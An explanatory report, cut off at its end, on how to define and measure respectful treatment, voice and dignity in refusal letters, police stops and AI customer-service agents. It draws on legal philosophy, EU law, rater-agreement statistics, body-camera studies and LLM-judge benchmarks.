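Ryan (2026), in *Dignity as recognition respect*, starts from three British court cases about withdrawing life support from infants with severe brain damage. Macklin's substitute for dignity, respect for autonomy, gives little guidance in these cases because the infants had no autonomy to respect. Drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Ryan argues that treating someone with dignity means giving the morally important facts about them their proper weight when deciding what to do, and acting accordingly. This is close to the consideration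 component of voice, and a counterfactual test can provide some evidence of it.

For writing criteria, Macklin's objection is mostly right. An item such as "the letter respects the applicant's dignity" leaves each rater to supply a definition, and raters already disagree enough about respect. But the replies to Macklin give reason not to replace dignity with politeness only. For a decision about a benefit or a job, four components of dignity seem worth separating.

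The first is freedom from humiliation. A letter should not mock or blame the applicant, or accuse her of dishonesty without grounds. This is a minimum standard, and checking it takes judgement, because a sentence that seems matter-of-fact to one person may seem contemptuous to another.

An evaluator can check for treatment as an individual by asking whether the letter would still be correct if the office sent it to somebody else who lost under the same rule. If it would, nothing in it is specific to the recipient. Treating people as individuals is compatible with Leventhal's consistency rule, since the office can apply one rule to everyone and still address each person's facts.

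People can also have a claim to reasons for a decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite the argument that someone who can't make sense of an important decision about her is harmed even if the decision is right. The last component is the ability to contest a decision. As they describe it, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron sees people in a legal procedure as responsible agents, not objects to decide upon.

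Giving reasons is also part of informational justice, and contesting a decision overlaps with voice. An evaluator who sums separate scores for dignity, voice and explanation may therefore count the same paragraph of a letter three times.

### What contesting a decision is for

A criterion for contestability depends on why contesting matters. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare several accounts of why it does, for courts that use AI to help judges.

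On the utilitarian account, drawn from the legal scholar Richard Posner, a good procedure minimises the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. Suppose an office sends 10,000 refusal letters, adding proper reasons costs 4 per letter, and each error that applicants expose saves society 500. Adding the reasons costs 40,000 in total, which is worthwhile if they expose more than 80 errors. On this account, an explanation that misdescribes how the system decided is nearly useless, because it leads applicants to look for the wrong mistakes. Applicants also have no claim to an explanation if none would expose enough errors to justify its cost.

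Ronald Dworkin argued that people have a right to win when the law is on their side, even if society would be better off otherwise, but he still valued procedure for its accuracy. Dignitarians value participation for its own sake, because letting people take part treats them as rational agents. Metikoš and van Domselaar think this view makes a merely plausible explanation acceptable, as long as it gives the person something to contest. After all, human judges don't reveal the upbringing or mood behind their rulings either, and litigants contest the reasons given in the judgment.

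The relational account starts from actual people, who may be poor, frightened or bad with computers. An explanation has to make sense to the person receiving it, and the process has to convey that she is an equal member of society. The explanation doesn't necessarily have to be accurate. Two of the account's main advocates, Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, hold that conveying trustworthiness requires people to feel that authorities care about them, which need not involve honesty. Someone could therefore feel respected after receiving a friendly, readable explanation that is false.

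Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer the relational account but see this danger, and warn that explanations could become "procedural sedatives". They therefore also require explanations to match what the system actually did, even if that sometimes means using a simpler and less accurate model. This combination is sensible, and it needs two kinds of check. A reader can judge from the letter whether an applicant could follow the reasons and use them. Checking whether they are the real reasons requires testing the system, with something like the counterfactual test.

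### Two European laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, already protects voice in some cases. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A benefit office would more often rely on legal authorisation, for which the article requires suitable safeguards but leaves the details to the authorising law.

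Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't mention explanations. The EU's Court of Justice has derived a right to an explanation by reading several of the regulation's articles together, and in a 2025 ruling it said the right's main purpose is to enable people to contest decisions. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so criteria copied from the 2016 text may need updating.

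Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to explain certain decisions they make on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the official wording reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). High-risk systems include those for selecting job applicants and judging eligibility for public benefits, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

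Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act as a whole began to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several parts of Chapter III for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 (recital 40, EUR-Lex). But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists eleven changes, none of them to that article.

In practice, the duty may not help many people yet. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so organisations can argue that the duty applies to no systems before December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

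Article 22 provides for voice and contestation, but only where no human takes a meaningful part in the decision. Article 86 also applies when an official decides with a system's help, but it gives people no right to speak before the decision. Neither article requires an office to write to people respectfully.

### What developers ask of their models

Some of the documents AI companies publish about how their models should behave cover respect for users. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should maintain basic dignity in its dealings with users and ignore a business's instructions to demean them in ways they wouldn't want. Claude should also tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

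OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a rule on refusals from a 2025 version. Under this rule, refusals should typically be one sentence long, with a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't comply, and they should "never be preachy". This protects users from lectures, but a benefit office that followed the same rule would send something close to the one-word notice. Someone refused by a chatbot can usually ask elsewhere, while an applicant has only one benefit office. Criteria for respectful conversation therefore can't simply be applied to decisions about what people are entitled to.

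Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models follow such documents. They used 46 statements from the Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from Google's rules for the Sparrow chatbot. For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test it, and the researchers kept 20. They gave the 2,360 prompts to 16 models, and another model judged whether each response complied.

Their main measure, "three-way consistency", uses a company's model to judge whether responses from that company's models follow its own document. This seems a fair minimum, since the company has little reason to object to the judge. Anthropic's models scored 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad responses, so the scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, and all three companies have since released newer models. A model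 that misreads a rule could make the same mistake when writing a response and when judging it, though judges from three companies gave similar average scores.

Scores depended heavily on how the criteria were worded, which is the more useful finding for anyone writing them. One statement in the Model Spec asks the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Models scored badly on it, partly because the judges followed the wording and marked down potentially life-saving instructions for CPR. On the refusal rule, Claude models did poorly because their refusals were long and contained commentary. A benefit office could make a similar mistake with an item such as "the letter does not argue with the applicant". The item would be meant to prevent condescension, but a strict judge would fail any letter that explained why the applicant's argument was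 rejected.

### A rubric for two refusal letters

The following example is an illustration, with invented letters and rules. Two applicants are in the same position as before. Each has 12,400 in her account, says that 3,000 belongs to her sister, and has no signed agreement. The office correctly refuses both. This is letter A:

> Thank you for telling us about your situation. We know how stressful money worries can be, and we have carefully considered everything you told us. Unfortunately, you are not eligible for this benefit. We are sorry this is not the news you hoped for, and we wish you all the best.

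And this is letter B:

> We have refused your claim because your savings are above the limit of 10,000. Your account held 12,400 on 3 March. You told us that 3,000 of this belongs to your sister. We count money in your account as yours unless a signed agreement shows that it belongs to someone else, and you told us that you don't have one. If you find one, please send it to us. You can appeal by phone, by post or online until 14 April. An official who has not worked on your claim will decide the appeal.

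According to the log, the office asked both applicants for their side before its system made any recommendation.

| Item | Where to check | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The office asked for her side before the system made a recommendation | Log | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The letter restates her main argument correctly | Letter and her submission | No | Yes |
| 3. It explains why that argument succeeded or failed | Letter and rules | No | Yes |
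| 4. It gives the rule and the facts that decided the case | Letter and file | No | Yes |
| 5. It would be wrong for someone else who lost under the same rule | Letter | No | Yes |
| 6. It contains no mockery, blame or unfounded accusation | Letter | Yes | Yes |
| 7. It explains how to appeal, by when, and what evidence could help | Letter | No | Yes |
| 8. Changing a decisive statement changes the decision | Counterfactual test | Not tested | Not tested |

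Letter A passes two of the first seven items and letter B passes all seven. Letter A is warmer, and some applicants might well prefer it. Warmth earns no credit under item 6, which only rules out humiliation. An office that wants its letters to be kind as well as informative would need to add an item for kindness, and its raters would probably disagree about that item more than about the others.

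Small changes in the items' wording would change the result. If item 2 asked only whether the office acknowledged her comments, letter A would pass because it claims to have considered everything. Item 2 instead requires the letter to restate her argument correctly, which is harder to fake with a stock phrase. Item 3 covers arguments that succeed as well as those that fail, so the same rubric can score letters that grant a benefit.

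Nobody can score item 8 from a letter, because the system behind letter B might have based its decision on the bank balance alone and then written a good answer to an argument that could not have changed the outcome. To find out, the office would have to run the counterfactual test on the system, preferably across many files.

Checking for equal status, as Barclay conceives it, also requires more than one letter. Suppose the office sends letters like B to applicants who write fluently and letters like A to everyone else. Each letter would get the same score as before, and the unequal treatment would appear only when someone compared the two groups' scores.

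## Asking people to rate treatment

A log can't show whether an applicant felt heard, and a rubric can't settle whether a sentence in her letter sounds contemptuous, so researchers have to ask people. They usually split the experience into several short questions, have people answer each on a numbered scale, and average the answers.

### Colquitt's questionnaire

Workplace researchers have a standard set of such questions. Jason Colquitt, who also led the two meta-analyses of workplace justice mentioned earlier, published it in *On the Dimensionality of Organizational Justice* (2001). People answer its 20 questions about a particular outcome, such as a pay rise or a grade, on a scale from 1 (to a small extent) to 5 (to a large extent).

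| Kind of justice | Questions | Examples of what they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | 4 | Does the outcome reflect your effort? Is it justified by your performance? |
| Procedural | 7 | Could you express your views? Were the procedures free of bias? Could you appeal? |
| Interpersonal | 4 | Did the person in charge treat you politely? With dignity? |
| Informational | 5 | Was that person candid with you? Did they explain the procedures thoroughly? |

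Colquitt used factor analysis, which identifies answers that rise and fall together, to check that these are four separate things. If people who give high marks for politeness also give high marks for dignity, but often give low marks for candour, then politeness and dignity probably reflect one underlying judgement (a factor) and candour another. Colquitt compared versions with one to four factors in two samples, one of students and one of employees, and four factors fitted best.

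Voice may need its own factor. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, gave the questionnaire to people in the public sector. They found the same four dimensions and signs of a separate one for voice.

Reporting only the average of the seven procedural questions can hide a lack of voice. Two of the questions are about voice, and the other five are about rules such as consistency and accuracy. Suppose a benefit office follows its rules perfectly but never lets anyone speak. An applicant might give it 5 out of 5 on each question about rules and 1 on each question about voice. Her average would be 27 ÷ 7, or about 3.9.

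### Reliability, agreement and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 as people's answers to the questions correlate more strongly. Colquitt's four sets of questions had alphas from just under 0.8 to above 0.9, and a Spanish-language version that 127 workers filled in had an alpha of 0.87.

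A high alpha partly reflects asking the same thing repeatedly. Four questions whose answers correlate at 0.5 on average give an alpha of 0.80, and eight give 0.89. Colquitt's interpersonal scale has separate questions about politeness, dignity and respect, and many people probably answer all three from one general impression.

When several people rate the same case, researchers also check whether the raters agree. The simple percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two raters read the same 100 refusal letters and mark each one as respectful or not. Each marks 90 as respectful, and they agree on 88 letters: 84 that both think respectful and 4 that neither does. But two people who each gave out 90 "respectful" marks at random would agree on about 82 letters by luck, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond luck, as a share of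 the most there could be:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These raters agree poorly on the letters an office would most want to find. Of the 16 letters that at least one rater objected to, both objected to only 4.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report correlations, which can hide differences in how strict raters are. If one rater gives three letters 5, 4 and 3 and a stricter one gives them 4, 3 and 2, their scores correlate perfectly although they never agree. A high correlation is enough for ranking letters, but not for deciding whether a letter meets a minimum score of 4.

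Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Two raters who only look for the word "sorry" will agree almost perfectly, but their scores will be a poor measure of respect.

### Who does the rating

Raters differ in what they know about a case, so they can answer different questions about it.

| Rater | What the rater has to go on | Question the rater can answer |
|---|---|---|
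| Decision subject | Her own case and how it felt | Did she feel heard and respected? |
| Trained observer | Many cases and a coding manual | Did the official do certain things, such as give a reason? |
| Member of an affected community | Many cases and experience of similar treatment | How might people with this background take it? |
| Paid annotator from outside | The text and some instructions | How does it read to a stranger? |

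The applicant at the hearing may have noticed the official glance at his phone while she talked about her sister, which a transcript wouldn't show. But she has been to only one hearing, so she can't tell whether this official listens less than others. A trained observer can compare hundreds of hearings but doesn't know what was at stake for her. An annotator who has never claimed a benefit may not realise that a routine question about who shares the applicant's bed sounds like an accusation. None of them can tell whether the applicant's comments changed the decision. Finding that out requires something like the counterfactual test.

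These roles can overlap. If a researcher trains and pays members of an affected community to rate treatment, their ratings will reflect both the manual and their own experience.

Raters can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. If two people disagree about whether an official gave a reason, one of them probably missed something or the instructions were unclear. If they disagree about whether the official was respectful, both may be accurately reporting how it struck them. Training raters until they all agree will raise kappa in either case, but in the second it may erase what the project set out to measure.

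### From rated utterances to a model of respect

Police body cameras gave researchers recordings of more real encounters than a team of observers could have collected in person. In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (2017), Voigt, Camp and colleagues had people rate short excerpts of what officers said to drivers in Oakland, California. They then built an older kind of language model that estimates respect from features of the wording, and used it to score officers' speech. The footage covered 981 stops and 36,738 officer utterances, according to Colorlines, a news site about race.

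In one study, officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white drivers, even after the researchers adjusted for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, the location and how the stop ended. Later attempts to score respect from transcripts build on this study. However, its raters judged excerpts, so their ratings would not show when an officer spoke courteously but ignored every question.

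The Oakland police later ran a four-hour course on procedural justice, with a module on respectful speech. In *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training*, Camp, Voigt and colleagues (2024) checked whether officers followed the course's advice. The researchers compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training with 302 from the four weeks after. They recorded whether the officer did five things the course recommended, instead of asking for an overall rating of respect. Human coders looked for two of them, and software searched the transcripts for wording that signalled the other three.

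| Act | Who or what detected it | Check on accuracy | Odds after training, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet the driver | Coders | Kappa 0.98 | 1.16 (not significant) |
| State the reason for the stop | Coders | Kappa 0.87 | 1.60 (borderline) |
| Reassure the driver | Software | F1 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Express concern for safety | Software | F1 0.89 | 1.81 |
| Use only formal titles | Software | F1 0.99 | 1.06 (not significant) |

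F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that were real with the share of real cases that the software flagged. It was lowest for reassurance, largely because people interpreted the idea more freely and counted remarks such as "I hear you", which the software missed.

The score for formal titles is nearly perfect, yet it isn't clear what the titles convey. Community members in the earlier research found informal language less respectful, but some officers told the trainers they used informal titles to build rapport with Black drivers. Whether "bro" sounds friendly or condescending probably depends on who says it to whom, and software can find every use of the word without distinguishing friendly uses from condescending ones.

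Officers used about 3.4 of the five acts per stop after training, up from 3.0. Many officers appear in the data only before or only after their training, which weakens the evidence that the course caused the increase. When the researchers compared the same officers before and after training, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

Recordings also let researchers study new questions later. Camp and colleagues went back to the transcripts to see whether officers invited drivers to ask questions, a simple form of voice, and found that the odds of this were 1.65 times as high after training. But nobody had asked the drivers how they felt, and the researchers say it is still unclear how closely officers' language matches drivers' impressions.

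### Philadelphia and the trouble with neutrality

*Measuring "What Matters" in 21st-century Policing* (2024) describes a test of broader ratings. Researchers worked with Philadelphia's police department and the city's civilian oversight commission, and coders rated footage of 233 randomly chosen traffic stops. The ratings were reliable overall and captured participation (voice), dignity and respect, and trustworthy motives, but correlations were lower for neutrality.

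Average scores also varied with the tone of the person stopped. The researchers took this as support for the protocol's validity, since the theory predicts that people respond better to fair treatment. But officers may also be curter with hostile drivers, or coders may give lower scores to everyone in an unpleasant scene.

Neutrality is hard to rate because it is mostly a comparison between people, and a recording of one traffic stop shows only one driver. Suppose an officer pulls a man over for a broken tail light, explains why, listens to him and then politely asks to search the car. A coder can see the explanation and the politeness. To judge neutrality, she would need to know whether the officer would have searched another driver's car, and whether he would have stopped that driver at all, which he usually decides before the conversation starts.

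A lack of neutrality is sometimes visible, as when an officer uses a slur, but other signs are ambiguous. Researchers in a similar Los Angeles project record whether officers imply that a driver doesn't belong in the neighbourhood. The Everyday Respect Project's *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), a presentation of early findings, notes that this is a central concern for residents but may also be appropriate investigative questioning. The project's raters can answer "not obvious from video", which would often be the right answer about neutrality.

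The Philadelphia result could also have a statistical cause. If coders rate nearly every stop as neutral, their scores barely vary, so small random differences between coders lower the correlation. The 100 letters above show the same effect, with 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.33.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring neutrality across many cases. Raters in the 2017 Oakland study scored officers' respect without having to judge whether any officer was biased, and the researchers found the disparity by comparing the scores for Black and white drivers. A benefit office could do the same with its letters, or change only the applicant's name in a file and check whether the resulting letter is colder.

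### Three groups of raters in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles project aimed to preserve disagreement about respect rather than average it out. Its researchers surveyed more than 2,000 residents, held interviews and focus groups, studied police training manuals and rode along with officers. They found that people often want opposite things from the same kind of talk. For *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited raters from three groups: people with experience in law enforcement, people with a history of arrest or incarceration, and residents with neither.

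The footage came from about 1,000 stops between September 2021 and September 2022. For some stops, one to four raters each scored how respectful the officer and the driver were, from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), and explained their scores in writing. In all, 27 raters produced 1,362 annotations.

Compared with unaffiliated residents, raters who had been arrested or incarcerated scored officers 0.55 points higher. Police-affiliated raters scored officers 0.53 points higher and drivers 0.84 points higher. Raters' age, race and gender made no significant difference.

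Only two of the 27 raters had been arrested or incarcerated, however, and only five had a police background. Two people are too few to represent everyone in Los Angeles who has been arrested. The figures would look the same whether arrest had lowered their expectations of the police or both happened to be generous raters.

Raters may have been responding partly to something other than treatment. They scored officers 1.36 points lower when the officer seemed to have a foreign accent, more than twice the gap between any two groups' ratings of officers. Perhaps those few officers were ruder or harder to follow, or the raters were prejudiced. Raters also gave officers lower scores when the driver had a foreign accent. The more likely concern there is that officers treated those drivers worse, but ratings alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

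#### A rubric for reasons

To compare the written reasons, Golazizian and colleagues drew up a rubric from procedural justice research, police training materials and their own fieldwork. For officers it has 35 yes-or-no elements under four headings:

- Emotional respect includes warmth, empathy and apologies, and on the other side insults and needless escalation.
- Professional respect includes greetings, introductions and staying calm.
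- Communicative respect includes asking for the driver's side, explaining the stop, checking that the driver understands and saying when the driver is free to go.
- Contextual moderators are circumstances that may excuse curtness, such as threats or a driver who won't stop shouting.

Voice is represented here by an invitation to speak and a chance to answer. No element covers whether the officer took the answer into account, and neutrality is represented mainly by biased language.

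The rubric scores the rater's explanation, not the stop itself. An LLM judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, marks which elements a written reason mentions. Suppose a rater mentions that the officer explained the stop, stayed calm and interrupted, and a model predicts that she will mention the explanation, the calm and the officer's warmth. Two of the model's three elements are correct, and they include two of the rater's three, so the model's F1 score is 0.67.

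#### Building the preference data

The researchers used these materials to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict how a particular person would rate a stop and why. The prompt contains the transcript and the rater's group, age, race and gender. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the raters' real answers, then trained it further on preference pairs.

The first used natural disagreement between raters. Each rater's own score and reasons were the preferred answer, and another rater's answer about the same stop was the rejected one. The same two answers can therefore appear in both orders, which is consistent because the prompt identifies the rater whose view the model should predict. Without that information, a reward model would get conflicting training signals from the same pair.

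The second method used the rubric to produce 10,612 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were the rater's own reasons and paraphrases of them. The rejected answers were model-written reasons that matched hers badly: more than half the elements they mentioned were wrong, they missed more than half of hers, or they credited the officer with warmth or empathy that she hadn't mentioned. The last condition targets language models' known tendency to describe everyone as warm.

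These pairs teach a model to predict how people judge treatment. They don't include better and worse versions of what an officer said, so they can't by themselves teach a model to treat people respectfully.

#### What the model learned

The rubric pairs improved the predicted reasons a little in every group. These are the results for ratings of officers:

| Raters | Number of raters | Annotations | F1 of reasons after fine-tuning | F1 after adding rubric pairs |
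|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested or incarcerated | 2 | 190 | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Police-affiliated | 5 | 300 | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Neither | 20 | 872 | 64.0% | 66.4% |
| All | 27 | 1,362 | 65.3% | 67.4% |

The overall figure for drivers rose from 68.1% to 69.9%. The predicted scores improved less consistently. The average error on officers fell from 0.74 to 0.70 points for police-affiliated raters but rose from 0.57 to 0.64 for unaffiliated residents.

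The model was most accurate for the raters who had been arrested or incarcerated, with an average error of 0.35 points on their ratings of officers after fine-tuning. That group had only two people, so the model had fewer rating habits to learn. The researchers held back only a tenth of the stops for testing, so this figure is probably based on around 20 annotations.

None of these numbers measures how much predicting each perspective improves on predicting one pooled score. The fine-tuned baseline model was already given the rater's group and demographics. Before fine-tuning, the model did better with that information in its prompt. That is encouraging, but a proper test would fine-tune the same model on the same annotations without the description of the rater, then compare the errors for each group.

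The differences between groups give a rough idea of how much error pooling their ratings would introduce. Raters with a police or arrest history gave 36% of the annotations and scored officers about 0.54 points higher than the rest. A single average would therefore be about 0.35 points too low for raters with that history and 0.2 points too high for the rest. The model's typical error is around half a point on a five-point scale, so these differences are worth correcting if the gap persists with more raters.

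The model also works from transcripts, while the raters had video, so it misses cues such as a sigh or a hand on the holster. Key says in *How researchers are learning what makes police stops feel respectful* that the project nonetheless plans to have AI models analyse roughly 30,000 stops. Any bias in the ratings of the first thousand could therefore end up in the scores of the rest.

### When the outcome leaks into the rating

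People who lose tend to rate the process lower than people who win, even when both get the same treatment. This is outcome contamination, and it can make one office look ruder than another when it is only stricter.

Suppose two benefit offices send equally good letters. In both, applicants who get the benefit rate their treatment 4.5 on average, and applicants who don't rate it 3.0. The first office grants 80% of claims, so its average rating is 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 4.2. The second deals with harder cases and grants 40%, so its average is 3.6. A manager who compared these averages would wrongly conclude that the second office treats applicants worse. If she compared only the refused applicants, she would find no difference.

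Raters' views of treatment are harder to separate from their reactions to the outcome when treatment varies with the outcome. Raters in Los Angeles scored officers as less respectful in stops that involved a search. Part of that difference could come from the search itself, which is unpleasant to watch. But the Everyday Respect Project also counted verbal attacks and insults, which leave less room for interpretation. Officers insulted drivers in 20 of 438 stops with a search and in 6 of 457 without one. Drivers also insulted officers more often in stops with a search. The lower ratings therefore probably reflect both worse behaviour and a worse outcome, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

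One remedy is to compare matched cases, which have the same outcome but different treatment. The two refusal letters in the previous section are such a pair, so a rater who prefers one of them can't be reacting to the decision. The cases should also match on whether the decision was correct, because people have good reason to be angry about a wrongful refusal, however the letter is written.

Researchers studying real encounters have to find comparable ones or adjust for differences statistically. The Oakland stops before and after training were similar in length, in who the drivers were and in how often they ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. Adjusting for the outcome did not change the increase in respectful acts.

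Matching people by outcome goes wrong if the treatment helped to cause the outcome. Suppose rude officers provoke some drivers into arguments that end in arrest. A researcher who compares only arrested drivers will then compare those who were provoked with those who were arrested by polite officers, and the second group may have behaved much worse from the start. The comparison also leaves out the worst effect of the rudeness, the arrests it caused. At a benefit office, this problem is smaller for letters than for hearings, because letters go out after the decision.

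For hearings, the office can ask applicants to rate their treatment before they learn the result, so that the result can't affect their answers, though their guesses about it still will. Keeping the result from observers is easier, because a researcher can cut the recording before the decision. The coders in Oakland who looked for greetings and reasons read each transcript only up to the point where both sides knew why the stop had happened, and they didn't know whether the officer had been trained yet.

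An early rating can't cover the reasons for the decision or the way the office announces it. To test these, the office could randomly send one of two versions of its letter to each applicant it has correctly refused, then ask how it treated them. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the office would need about 175 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The replies would come from people who had real money at stake and all received the same outcome. The angriest applicants might not write back, though, so the office should also check whether one letter gets fewer replies than the other.

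## Scoring treatment automatically

Golazizian and colleagues spent 18 months collecting human annotations of about 1,000 traffic stops. A large benefit office can send that many letters in a day, so it would need software to score them all. The usual choice is now an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score outputs in place of a human rater.

### From transcript to score

Older automatic measures count the words that a text shares with a model answer. They work badly for treatment, because "we considered your letter" and "we never considered your letter" share almost every word. An LLM judge can use the meaning of the whole text. Setting one up takes four steps:

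1. Prepare the transcript. A letter is ready as it is, but for a recorded hearing, software has to turn the speech into text and work out who said what. A mistake can credit the official with the applicant's words.
2. Write a rubric that defines each criterion and lists what shouldn't earn credit, such as stock apologies.
3. Give the model the rubric, the transcript and any facts it needs from the file, and ask for scores in a fixed format that a program can collect.
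4. Have people score a sample with the same rubric, and compare both the ranking of the cases and the scores themselves.

The comparison is the most important step because a judge will return a number from 1 to 5 even if that number doesn't measure anything.

### A benchmark of complaint handling

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test how AI agents handle customer complaints. Its benchmark, ServiceBench, has 2,500 scenarios in 184 categories, from damaged luggage to pests in hotel rooms. It covers airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride hailing and delivery. The scenarios are based on real public complaints to company accounts on X, but AI models filled in missing details, so much of the background is invented. The researchers then chose the most realistic of 14,373 candidate cases.

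An AI model, in most runs OpenAI's GPT-5, plays the customer. It is given the full story, which averages 291 words, and is told to reveal it gradually in messages of at most 50 words. The agent sees only a summary of the complaint and the company's records, so it has to ask about the rest. It can apologise, explain, refund the price, compensate for losses, or offer up to $200 of "goodwill", a voucher or credit that serves as an apology. The customer ends the conversation when it is satisfied or persuaded, or when the conversation stops making progress.

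GPT-5 then reads the finished dialogue as the judge and gives three scores from 1 to 5:

- Interactional justice is whether the agent responded to this customer's concern and feelings specifically, without falling back on stock phrases.
- Procedural justice is whether the agent explained what it knew, what was uncertain and what could realistically happen next.
- Distributive justice is whether the outcome was proportionate to the failure and its effects.

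The overall score is the plain average:

overall = (interactional + procedural + distributive) / 3

The judge's instructions say not to reward politeness, fluency or generosity by themselves, which should stop letters like A from scoring well on warmth alone. But "procedural justice" here mostly means clear information, which Colquitt would call informational justice, and no score is specifically for voice or neutrality. Averaging the scores also lets a good remedy make up for poor treatment. An agent with scores of 3, 3 and 5 gets the same 3.67 as one with 4, 4 and 3.

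These are the results for seven agents, averaged across the five industries:

| Agent | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Overall | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.54 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 3.65 | $41 |
| GPT-5 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.94 | 3.58 | $48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.94 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 3.10 | $58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.78 | 2.68 | 3.42 | 2.96 | $44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.53 | 2.50 | 3.23 | 2.75 | $38 |
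| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.93 | 2.54 | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.87 | 2.43 | $39 |

Every agent scored higher for its remedies than for either aspect of treatment. Spending more did not reliably help, since Qwen3-32B offered the most goodwill and came third. The judge slightly preferred DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT-5, but a company that counted accepted resolutions would have ranked GPT-5 higher, because the simulated customers accepted its handling in about 96% of cases, compared with about 89% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

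Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from human service agents, so a 3.5 for treatment might be better or worse than a typical call centre's score. The gap between remedy and treatment scores also doesn't prove that agents are worse at treatment, because the judge may mark treatment more strictly. Scores for experienced human staff on the same scenarios would help with both problems.

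### Compensation before understanding

Ng and colleagues also examined when agents first offered goodwill. They split each customer's story into separate facts and counted how many had come out by then.

| Agent | First offer in first reply | In second reply | Later | Never | Share of facts known at first offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
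| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 48.2% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 26.0% |

The simulation's design causes part of this. A 50-word opening message can't contain much of a 291-word story, so any agent that offers money in its first reply knows little of the story. But the agents could have asked a question first, and their instructions told them to ask when they needed to.

The agents seem to have fallen short because they did too little to find out the facts, not because they misjudged how serious a complaint was. Most of them offered more for worse failures, with GPT-5's average rising from about $42 for the mildest category to $60 for the most severe. When the researchers gave agents the customer's whole story at the start, all three justice scores rose, so the agents could evidently respond to the facts once they had them.

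In one published dialogue, a hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because maintenance couldn't turn off her shower. In its first reply, the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refunded the night, added a $100 credit and asked how her plans had been affected. She described going on an early hike exhausted, and asked why nobody could stop the shower. The agent confirmed the payments and said it was glad to have made things right. She accepted, but said she still wished someone had explained what happened. The agent had invited her to speak and then made no use of her answer, which is close to sham voice.

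Asking more questions is not necessarily better. In another dialogue, a customer wanted to know why his hotel booking had vanished. GPT-5 asked which room type he had chosen, how often he had clicked "Pay now" and what the subtotal was, and kept asking questions after he objected that he had already given the main details. An evaluator who measured voice by counting questions would have scored this conversation highly.

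The agents also adapted badly to different kinds of customer. They tended to wait for information from passive customers and to give in to aggressive ones. A benefit office whose system behaved this way would serve forceful applicants better than timid ones, and an average score would not show the difference.

Giving GPT-5 a standard written procedure for handling complaints raised its overall score from 3.45 to 3.92, while the goodwill it offered hardly changed. The interactional score rose most, from 3.17 to 3.86. The three other models tested gained about 0.4 points each. Examples of past cases raised GPT-5's overall score only to 3.67, and examples and procedures together raised it only to 3.58, perhaps because the model had difficulty reconciling the two.

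This is encouraging for an office that already has good manuals. However, a procedure may require an agent to do exactly what the judge's rubric rewards. That is fine if customers want the same things, but GPT-5's scores can't establish whether they do. Real customers would have to compare conversations held with and without the procedure.

### How far the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, three people scored 200 of the dialogues with the same rubric. The correlations below compare rankings, so a correlation of 1 means that two raters put the dialogues in the same order.

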